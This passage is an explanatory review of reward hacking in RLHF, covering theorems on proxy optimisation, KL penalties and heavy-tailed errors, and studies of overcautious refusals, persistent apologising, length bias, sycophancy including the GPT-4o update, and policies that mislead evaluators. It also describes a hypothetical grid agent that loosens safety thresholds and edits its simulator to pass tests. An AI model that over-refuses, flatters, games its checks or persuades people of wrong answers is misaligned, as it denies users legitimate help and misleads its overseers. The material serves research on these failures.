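Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not quantify the possible loss. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be unlimited when a proxy ignores some of the features that matter. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, this result requires decreasing marginal utility (each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before) and increasing opportunity cost (each extra unit requires a larger sacrifice of something else).

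A small example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose an answer has directness $d$ and caution $c$, and its true value is $\log(dc)$. Both take up limited space in the answer, so $d^2 + c^2$ cannot exceed 100. The proxy measures only directness.

| Directness | Caution | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 7.1 | 7 | 3.9 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 9.99 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 9.9999 | 0.045 | −0.8 |

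At first, the policy can become more direct without becoming less cautious, and true value rises. After that, it can gain directness only by giving up caution. The last, tiny gains in directness require giving up nearly all the remaining caution, and true value falls without limit as caution approaches zero.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models. They argue that a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to write, training on that score does not push the policy toward the valid one.

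The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the score ignores a feature completely. A network that processes the whole response can respond to caution, and training on harmlessness comparisons encourages this. In the example, even a small weight on $\log c$ would stop the policy from reducing caution to zero. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comes much closer to the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also requires the features to compete, but an answer can often become clearer and safer at once. Finally, the loss is unlimited only if the true value has no lower bound, which is implausible for a tactless email but perhaps less so for help with a weapon.

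### Low average error, high regret

A reward model that takes every feature into account can still be wrong about rare responses. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) measure the consequences as *regret*, which is how far the trained policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable.

With a single prompt, the relationship between error and regret takes only a few steps to derive. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average absolute error over its data and $d_{\min}$ the share of the data made up by the rarest response. A fully optimised policy writes the response with the highest score. If that response is worse than the truly best one, the reward model's errors on the two must add up to at least the difference in true reward. Two errors can't add up to more than $\varepsilon/d_{\min}$ without pushing the average above $\varepsilon$,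 so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{d_{\min}}$$

A small enough average error therefore guarantees a good policy, but the required error can be too small to achieve. If the rarest response makes up a millionth of the data, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 points requires an average error of at most one ten-millionth of a point. There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models write) with a vocabulary of 50,000, so no dataset could make the bound informative. In more general settings, Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed level of expected error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

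This worst-case argument is weakest in assuming that a reward model's errors could be anywhere and of any size. Neural networks generalise, so a model that has learned to mark down gibberish will mark down most gibberish it has never seen. Hong and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy drops by only a few points on responses from unfamiliar language models. But a fully optimised policy can exploit the reward model even if it badly overrates only one response.

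### When the space of outcomes is very large

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most pessimistic argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent to maximise. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works, and its reward depends only on outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold no higher than the value of acting with no information. A randomly initialised robot is useless but harmless because it falls over and lies still, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward might cause a catastrophe by rearranging the world.

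They explain the main theorem with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and only one in a billion will turn out to be attainable. When the designer fixes the reward, nobody knows which ones those will be. Imagine sorting the outcomes at random into a billion groups, of which only one will be available. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the reward has to put a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group, or at least half of them if the designer will accept a 50% chance of safety. The information required is at least

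$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(p_{\text{safe}})\big)$$

where $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that an outcome is attainable, $V^\dagger$ the required chance of safety, $p_{\text{safe}}$ the share of outcomes that are safe, and Bern(*p*) a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. With these numbers, the KL term is about 4 bits and the total about 4 billion bits. One comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Bai and colleagues' first batch had 86,000.

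For a chatbot, the requirement depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the text of one reply to a known prompt, the policy can produce any reply, so $p_{\text{att}}$ is 1 and the requirement falls to about 4 bits. Covering more prompts raises it again, because each needs its own safe reply. The argument is stronger for agents that act over long periods. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

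The theorem also assumes, like Aouad and colleagues' theory, that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. This is the easiest premise to reject, because reward models do generalise. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into clusters and the agent generalises perfectly within a cluster but not between clusters. Its requirement depends on how often a whole cluster is attainable. They argue that a whole cluster could be attainable as rarely as a single outcome if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Neither theorem covers a reward model that generalises across clusters because it has learned a general principle, such as not disabling safety equipment.

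Aouad and colleagues use a similar model and reach a much milder conclusion, largely because they assume that the starting policy chooses responses without regard to quality. A policy that follows the data therefore loses nothing by moving away from the starting policy. In Marklund and colleagues' model, uninformed behaviour is much better than a typical attainable outcome, and optimisation loses that advantage. Language models resemble the second case in this respect, because a fine-tuned model's ordinary reply is far better than a random string of text.

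A developer can relax two other premises: that the designer fixes the reward in advance, and that the agent optimises it fully. Marklund and colleagues prove that relaxing the second is enough to beat uninformed behaviour. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy achieves this when the agent optimises it to some limited extent, provided that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. The proof does not show how to find that proxy or how far to optimise it.

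## What do policies do when they exploit a reward model?

Policies trained hard against a reward model tend to refuse too much, apologise, write at length, agree with the user, and argue persuasively for wrong answers. Each habit usually starts as a pattern in the comparisons. For instance, raters may often choose the longer answer because it contains more information. The reward model then learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy writes more than any rater wanted. Wang and colleagues call such cues "survivor features" because they survive when training combines many human criteria into one number. A policy can also add a paragraph or a compliment much more easily than it can learn to reason better.

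### Model error and rater error

Let $r$ be the reward model's score, $h$ the score that would predict the raters' choices perfectly, and $r^*$ the true quality, all on the same scale. The total error splits into two parts:

$$r - r^* = (r - h) + (h - r^*)$$

The term $r - h$ is model error, where the network mispredicts what raters would choose. The term $h - r^*$ is rater error, where the raters choose badly. More comparisons or a larger network can reduce model error, but a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would still pass all their mistakes on to the policy.

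A developer can distinguish reward model errors from rater errors by showing the policy's high-scoring responses to people like the original raters. If they dislike a response, the error is in the reward model. If they approve of it but a slower, better-informed check finds it wrong, the error is in the raters' judgment.

### Refusals, therapy and apologies

Bai and colleagues' early policies, trained in 2022, over-optimised harmlessness and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In the red-teaming comparisons, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, and a reply that avoided the subject was unlikely to be picked. The reward model therefore learned to score deflection highly on sensitive topics, and the policy came to treat almost any complaint as a sensitive topic.

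This looks like an error in the reward model. In the comparisons, raters preferred deflection to harmful replies in hostile conversations, which is no reason to prefer deflection when someone complains about a bad day. Bai and colleagues expected such a policy to be very hard to red-team but not very helpful, so it would have scored well on a safety test made up only of hostile prompts.

Llama 2, released in 2023, became known for a similar fault. In an example from Lambert's textbook, a user asked how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. The model refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being", then listed the `kill` command among useful tools. Later that year, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused a similar request. In both cases, a single alarming word seems to have influenced the model more than the rest of the prompt.

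Lambert warns against blaming RLHF alone for these refusals. The developers' data guidelines set the balance between safety and other goals, and system prompts (instructions the developer adds to every conversation) also affected the results. Still, Meta's experiments showed that adding safety data made Llama 2 refuse more legitimate prompts, so training did contribute. Lambert adds that such refusals have become less prominent as developers have narrowed the range of harms they train against.

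*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy got inflated rewards by apologising persistently, and training collapsed. Huang, Xia and colleagues give this as a single illustration and don't say how often the policy apologised or how the reward model learned to favour apologies. Refusals are a plausible source, since they often open with an apology and are preferred in comparisons on harmful prompts. If the reward model rewards the apology itself, the policy can raise its score on any prompt by apologising.

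Huang and colleagues also labeled a policy's responses to 100 prompts by hand as exploitative or normal, then compared the activations each response produced inside the policy. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploitative responses, 0.75 between two normal ones and 0.45 between one of each. The activations therefore carried information about exploitation that the score alone did not provide.

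### How a lopsided reward teaches refusal

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how unbalanced rewards lead to excessive refusals. They trained models that answer questions about images, using a hand-written reward rule designed to favour refusing.

| Prompt | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
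| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Under this rule, a policy that can't tell risky prompts from benign ones does best by refusing whenever the chance that a prompt is risky is above one third. In the basic training set, 36% of the prompts were risky and the rest were benign, so always refusing would earn an average of 0.12 points per prompt, while always answering would lose 0.12. In a second training set with ambiguous prompts added, always refusing would earn 0.72 points and always answering about zero. The full reward also subtracted 0.01 points per word, which favoured short refusals even more.

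A much larger model, acting as judge, checked responses for needless refusals, stock phrases and answers that ignored the question. It found these faults in 42.6% of responses from a 2-billion-parameter policy trained and tested without ambiguous prompts, and in 48.1% when training and testing included ambiguous prompts. A 32-billion-parameter policy had these faults in only 18.3% of its responses to clear-cut prompts, but the judge rated 54.9% of that policy's responses as worse than those from the same model before reinforcement learning.

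Yao and colleagues then changed the rule so that answering ambiguous prompts scored higher than refusing them, and added credit for using words from a reference answer. The rate of faulty responses to clear-cut prompts fell to 25.5% for the small policy and 11.9% for the large one. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the bias towards refusal. The study also has no learned reward model, so it demonstrates only the last step, in which an unbalanced reward produces a policy that refuses too much.

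### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) traced an early case of length bias. They trained a policy against a reward model that had learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the policy wrote longer, lower-quality answers.

Better reward models have not removed the effect. Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model with the best average on RewardBench 2, using four standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and one adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

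| Policy | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,218 | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| ReMax | 2,916 | 25.1% | 21.8% |
| GRPO | 3,012 | 25.6% | 22.7% |
| RLOO | 3,174 | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| REINFORCE++ | 3,252 | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The trained policies rank in the same order by raw win rate as by answer length. The policy with the longest answers gained 10.6 points in raw win rate but only 5.9 after adjusting for length, the smallest adjusted gain of the four. All four policies still improved after the adjustment, so training did more than make their answers longer. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy grew by only 15% to 21%, and the adjustment removed a smaller share of its gains.

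Length bias can involve both rater error and model error. Hurried raters may choose a long answer because it looks thorough, and a reward model may keep raising the score at lengths that would bore those same raters. The adjusted win rate cannot separate the two errors, and it may also remove some credit for detail that readers found useful.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false claim or praising weak work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for its cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which one the rater chose. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response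 more likely to be chosen, but when the user is wrong, a response can't both be truthful and match the user's beliefs.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) repeated the search at Meta on three datasets. They used an AI grader to score how much each response agreed with the user's claims. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often the raters' preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative.

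| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these small differences weaken the simple story in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. But optimisation can turn a small difference in the labels into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with a false claim scores $\Delta$ points more than every response that corrects it. If $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

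$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 35.5 times for every 24.9 times it lost. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of about 0.35 points. Suppose a reward model turned this gap into a fixed bonus for agreeing, and the policy agreed with false claims 20% of the time before training. The optimal policy would agree with them 26% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 90% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1.

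The effect also depends on the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues point out that there is little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false claims before optimisation. If it does so 0.1% of the time, the same bonus raises the rate to only about 3% with $\beta$ at 0.1. But under stronger optimisation, with $\beta$ at 0.05, the rate reaches 55%. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

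Assuming a fixed bonus for agreement is pessimistic, because raters often had good reason to prefer agreement. In HH-RLHF the difference was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. A reward model that could distinguish these cases would give much less reward for endorsing mistakes. One that couldn't check the claim might reward agreement whether or not the claim was valid, which would be model error even though most of the labels were sensible.

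Chatbot Arena's voters did favour agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it by 2.3 points. A perfect reward model of the Arena voters would therefore encourage sycophancy on such claims, and one of the Community Alignment annotators would slightly discourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may pick the response they personally like, while a study about values may prompt annotators to judge more carefully.

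### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Lambert cites a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model congratulated the user on stepping into something very big. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

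OpenAI published its own explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to another. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

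That can happen even if each signal scores flattery the same way as before. Suppose flattery lowers a reply's score by 1 point on the primary signal and raises it by 1.5 points on user feedback. Flattery then lowers the combined score by 0.25 points if the primary signal has 70% of the weight, but raises it by 0.25 if the two signals are weighted equally. OpenAI has not published the real weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time, and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

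OpenAI's tests missed the problem. None of the automated tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the results of the tests it did run generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

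The user trial could not be an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal measured. People who click thumbs-up on flattery will also tend to prefer a flattering model in a trial. The feedback signal may have predicted their approval well, so this looks more like an error by the raters than by the reward model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

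### Wrong answers that convince people

Rater error is hardest to notice when a policy gets better at persuading the people who check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

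They trained one reading policy against a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model, so the programming reward checked only whether the code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who usually wrote a couple of simple tests. The correlation between the two-test check and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

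People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The false-approval columns cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in overall approval (points) | False approval before | False approval after |
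|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the answers more often, even though the answers were hardly more often correct. After training, the reading policies invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming policy wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen in training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote more varied tests, so they had not become careless.

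A perfect model of these evaluators would have approved about two thirds of the wrong answers on the reading task after training, as the evaluators did. Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness as the reward. Those policies answered correctly more often and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so reinforcement learning did not cause the problem by itself.

The training set-up had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The policy received only a small fraction of the passage, and in about 86% to 88% of cases that text did not contain enough information to answer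 the question. When they reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to the policy and the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, switched to a newer language model, and let the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages again, the policy's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, but it learned little, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

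Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The false-approval figures still record what people did, but those for the reading task are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The policy lacked the information to answer most reading questions correctly, and the reward models could never check an answer against the passage, so training mainly rewarded persuasion. The programming result is less compromised because the reward was based on real tests of the code, though about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short. The original researchers replied that they had limited the reading reward models intentionally, since real raters often can't check long documents. If so, the reading experiment is a warning about tasks too long or difficult for raters to verify. When the reward model could check answers against the passage, training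 taught the policy to answer correctly.

### Other explanations

Some of these habits may have nothing to do with the reward model. Language models learn from text in which people flatter, pad and apologise, and some users may want agreement or long answers. Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | How common the habit is | How raters react to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Similar before and after reward training, whatever the reward | Either way |
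| Model error | More common after training | They dislike it |
| Rater error | More common after training | They approve until they have more time or information |
| What users want | More common after training | They approve even when well informed |

Pretraining is often part of the explanation, because training amplifies behaviour that the starting policy already shows. But the reward also matters, as several comparisons show by changing only the reward and keeping the same starting model. Yao and colleagues' small policy gave 42.6% faulty responses under one reward rule and 25.5% under another. In several of their settings, faulty responses were also more common than average among responses whose reward had risen since the start of reinforcement learning, so the reward was selecting for them. The GPT-4o update also changed a model's behaviour in a product already in use, mainly through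 further training after pretraining.

Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 trained models a description of the user just before each question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points with no change to the weights. A developer who measures sycophancy only in a deployed assistant with memory could therefore blame the reward model for an effect of the context.

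The claim that users want agreement has some support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. The second finding weakens the first as evidence of what people want. Someone who trusts a sycophantic model because it seems impartial is wrong about its impartiality, and might trust it less after learning that it agrees with everyone. Researchers could test this better by telling participants how the model treats people with the opposite opinion, then asking again which version they prefer.

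Whether a refusal counts as exploitation depends on the developer's intentions as much as the user's. If a developer knowingly accepts some needless refusals in exchange for fewer dangerous answers, a policy that produces them is doing what the developer chose. The policy is exploiting the reward model when it refuses requests it should answer under the developer's own guidelines, such as how to stop a Linux process. Sycophancy needs a similar standard, because a policy should agree with users who are right. It can lower its rate of agreement by contradicting people more often, including those who are correct.

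## Does keeping the policy close to its starting point prevent exploitation?

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can keep training from collapsing, but it does not guarantee that higher reward model scores mean better responses. KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed, and some small changes do a lot of harm.

### The case for a penalty

Raters usually compare responses from a model much like the starting policy, so the reward model should be most accurate on responses that this policy often writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy also keeps the trained policy where its language is known to be reasonable.

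The optimal penalised policy, $\pi^*$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all responses, then for any policy $\pi$ the objective for one prompt satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second costs nothing only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

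Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the starting policy as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. They point out that without the KL penalty, maximising the reward makes the policy collapse onto the highest-scoring responses, however unlikely those were under the starting policy.

Suppose the starting policy writes a bad response one time in a million, and the reward model gives all other responses the same score. The bad response makes up half of the optimal policy's output if it scores $13.8\beta$ points more than the rest. That is 13.8 points when $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.014 points when $\beta$ is 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used.

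### Is a penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. With a stronger penalty, the gold reward levelled off earlier. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward about the same, which widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold reward was therefore similar to stopping training early. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm.

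Stopping early is useful if a developer knows when to stop, but no value of $\beta$ is safe for every reward model, because multiplying all the scores by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by 10. To find a $\beta$ that stops training near the peak in true quality, the developer needs some measure of that quality.

More recent experiments suggest that a penalty can do more than early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions and stopped the runs early based on their win rates. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the final policy's responses to reference responses.

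| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The comparison somewhat favours the penalised methods because the researchers tuned the strength of each penalty, and the unpenalised runs had no such setting.

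Gradient regularisation, their own method, leaves the policy free to move away from its starting point. It penalises large gradients, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one is probably wrong, since true quality tends to change gradually. The method does not protect against a reward model that overrates a broad class of responses, such as all long answers.

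Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, $k$ rounds of this lead to the same optimal policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/k$, so the policy may move further from where it began. On a summarisation task, a policy with 1 billion parameters did better with resets than with any fixed penalty they tried. Scored by a gold reward model, it beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model. This suggests that the route a policy takes can matter as well as how far it moves. But on general instruction following, the fixed penalty did slightly better than resets at 1.5 billion parameters (27.6% against 27.1%) and clearly better at 3 billion (52.8% against 49.2%).

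### Rare, extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes rare errors of enormous size. Their result depends on whether the errors have a heavy tail. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. For example, the tail is heavy if $P(X > x)$ falls as $1/x^3$, whereas normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

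Suppose the scores have a heavy tail. Choose a high threshold $t$, and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. These responses then add at least about $c$ to the average score, because each scores more than $t$. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence from the starting policy falls towards zero as $t$ rises. It does not disappear with a light tail, because the logarithm then grows at least as fast as $t$. The table gives the divergence when $c$ is 10, for a heavy tail of $1/x^3$ and a light tail of $e^{-x}$.

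| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The average score rises by about 15 points in every row with the heavy tail and by 10 with the light tail. In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves as it did before in 99.999% of cases. If its extreme scores are errors, it has gained 15 points of reward without becoming more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

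The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true quality might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score most easily by making its rare errors more extreme.

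They demonstrated this with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They treated a learned reward model as the true reward and created a proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The policy eventually filled its responses with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion.

Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result if they are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true quality then grows without bound as the penalty weakens, provided that true quality has a light tail but no upper limit. In simulations of best-of-*n* with up to 65,536 samples, true quality kept rising when the errors followed a normal distribution. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined, even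 though true quality varied twice as much as the errors.

### Do real reward models make such errors?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama 2 chat model. The OpenAssistant scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked approximately normal, so their tails were light. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens also had light tails.

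Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also used an automated search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, but the natural logarithm of its probability under the Llama model was about −1,340, so the model would almost never write it. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the Llama model would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from it.

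The paper misstates how much reward that policy would gain. It gives the gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but the product is 0.0190. Adding the two numbers instead gives the printed answer, so the ordinary average was probably −0.3329. Either gain is tiny for a shift of more than 13 nats from the starting policy, so the error does not affect the conclusion that this sequence offers no way to exploit the reward model while staying close to that policy.

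These tests are reassuring about one kind of failure in two older reward models. But they measured the tail of the scores, which only suggests what the tail of the errors looks like, and they searched only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

Light tails also do not prevent over-optimisation if errors depend on quality. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes large, normally distributed errors on responses within one standard deviation of the average but none on the rest. Nearly all extreme scores then belong to ordinary responses that the reward model overrates, so average quality is no more than about one standard deviation above the mean, however high the score. Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF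 has worked as well as it has.

### Large changes in behaviour for a few nats

A policy can also change its behaviour greatly within a small KL budget when the reward model's errors are ordinary. If a model opens 5% of its answers by praising the question, making it do so every time uses only 3 nats, however long the answers are. With 10 nats, a policy can do in every response something that the starting policy did once in 22,000.

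In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested how a policy uses such a budget. They trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student, and the base model, Mixtral, generated the student's lines. The teacher earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The researchers limited the total divergence to 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

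With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Empty replies from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of it. An AI judge preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

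Anyone tracking only the average divergence per token would have missed this change, because that average was low. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation without raising the divergence budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies were at least as common. They therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence. Their reward was a crude sentiment score, so the experiment shows how little divergence a policy can need to learn a bad behavior, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in RLHF.

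Cohen and colleagues also point out that a policy can stay close to a model of people without staying close to the people themselves. Suppose people never do something, but a model trained on their text gives it a 0.1% chance because the text doesn't rule it out. A policy that matches the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people and asks for help when those models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

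### Stricter measures of distance

KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of how much more likely each response has become. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the chi-squared average. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table above, KL falls from 1.1 in the first row to 0.0003 in the last, while chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to 100 million.

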